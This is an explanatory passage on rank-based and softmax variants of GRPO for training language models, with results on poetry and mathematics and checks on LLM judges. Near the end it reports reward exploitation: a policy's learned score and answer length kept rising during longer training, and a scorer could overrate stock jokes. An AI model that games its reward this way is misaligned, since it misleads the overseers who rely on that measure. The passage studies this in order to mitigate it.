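### SoftmaxGRPO on poetry

Hernandez and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write poems from short instructions. The reward measured how many words a poem shared with an expert's reference poem and how many of those words appeared in the same order. It did not use people's preferences or a judge. GRPO and SoftmaxGRPO used the same reward, data and group size.

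A larger Qwen model then marked the poems on seven criteria, such as rhythm, imagery and word choice. The policy's poems scored 35.0 out of 100 before training, 53.7 after SFT, 54.6 after GRPO and 68.0 after SoftmaxGRPO. A second judge, from a different model family, gave SoftmaxGRPO only 59.2 but ranked the methods in a similar order. This judge had no part in training, so the policy could not have gained its lead by learning the judge's errors from the reward.

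To check the judge, one person marked 30 poems without knowing which model had written each one. The correlation between the person's marks and the judge's was 0.74, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. A different reader might have agreed less with the judge, since trained and general readers often disagree. If the 30 poems included clumsy ones from the untrained model, some of the agreement may come from telling bad poems from competent ones, which is easier than choosing between two good ones. On meeting summaries, where facts matter more, the correlation was 0.89.

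Some of the gain may come from how GRPO handles near-equal scores. Most new poems share few words with any particular reference poem, so scores within a group are probably close, and GRPO would turn small, accidental differences in vocabulary into large advantages. Hernandez and colleagues did not test this explanation on poetry, and they compared SoftmaxGRPO with DPO only on mathematics.

The temperature, τ, also needs to be chosen carefully. With groups of four responses, accuracy on school mathematics problems was about 75 per cent for τ between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell to 31.7 per cent for τ at 10. The recommended range of 0.1 to 0.3 is for scores between 0 and 1. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no fixed range, so a developer would have to rescale them first.

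### Whether ranks discard too much

A poem that is far better than its three rivals gets the same +2 as one that is barely better. Choi and colleagues defend this on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps. But the gaps also carry information, because a wider gap means a stronger preference under the Bradley–Terry formula.

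Repeated sampling recovers some of this information. If the scorer's errors are random, the brilliant poem will come first in nearly every group, while a poem with a tiny lead will often lose and so have a small average advantage. This fails when the scorer has a slight but consistent preference, such as one for rhyme.

In Pronesti and colleagues' mathematics experiments with a learned scorer, rank-based advantages averaged 37.1 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.4 for ordinary GRPO advantages. With an exact checker, GRPO did better, averaging 37.4 against 36.0 for ranks. This pattern fits the idea that reward magnitudes are useful only when they are accurate, but the differences are small and come from a single seed.

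Ranking answers does not prevent exploitation either. Pronesti and colleagues' method, G3PO, ranks answers first by correctness and then by the learned score. When they tripled the training length, the learned score still rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers grew from 395 to 740 tokens. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 under GRPO, because a wrong answer could never outrank a right one.

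Some of the SemEval prompts require a joke to include two given words, which a program can check, although no program can check whether the joke is funny. Ranking jokes first by whether they include the words would stop the scorer from rewarding jokes that omit them, but the scorer could still overrate a stock punchline.
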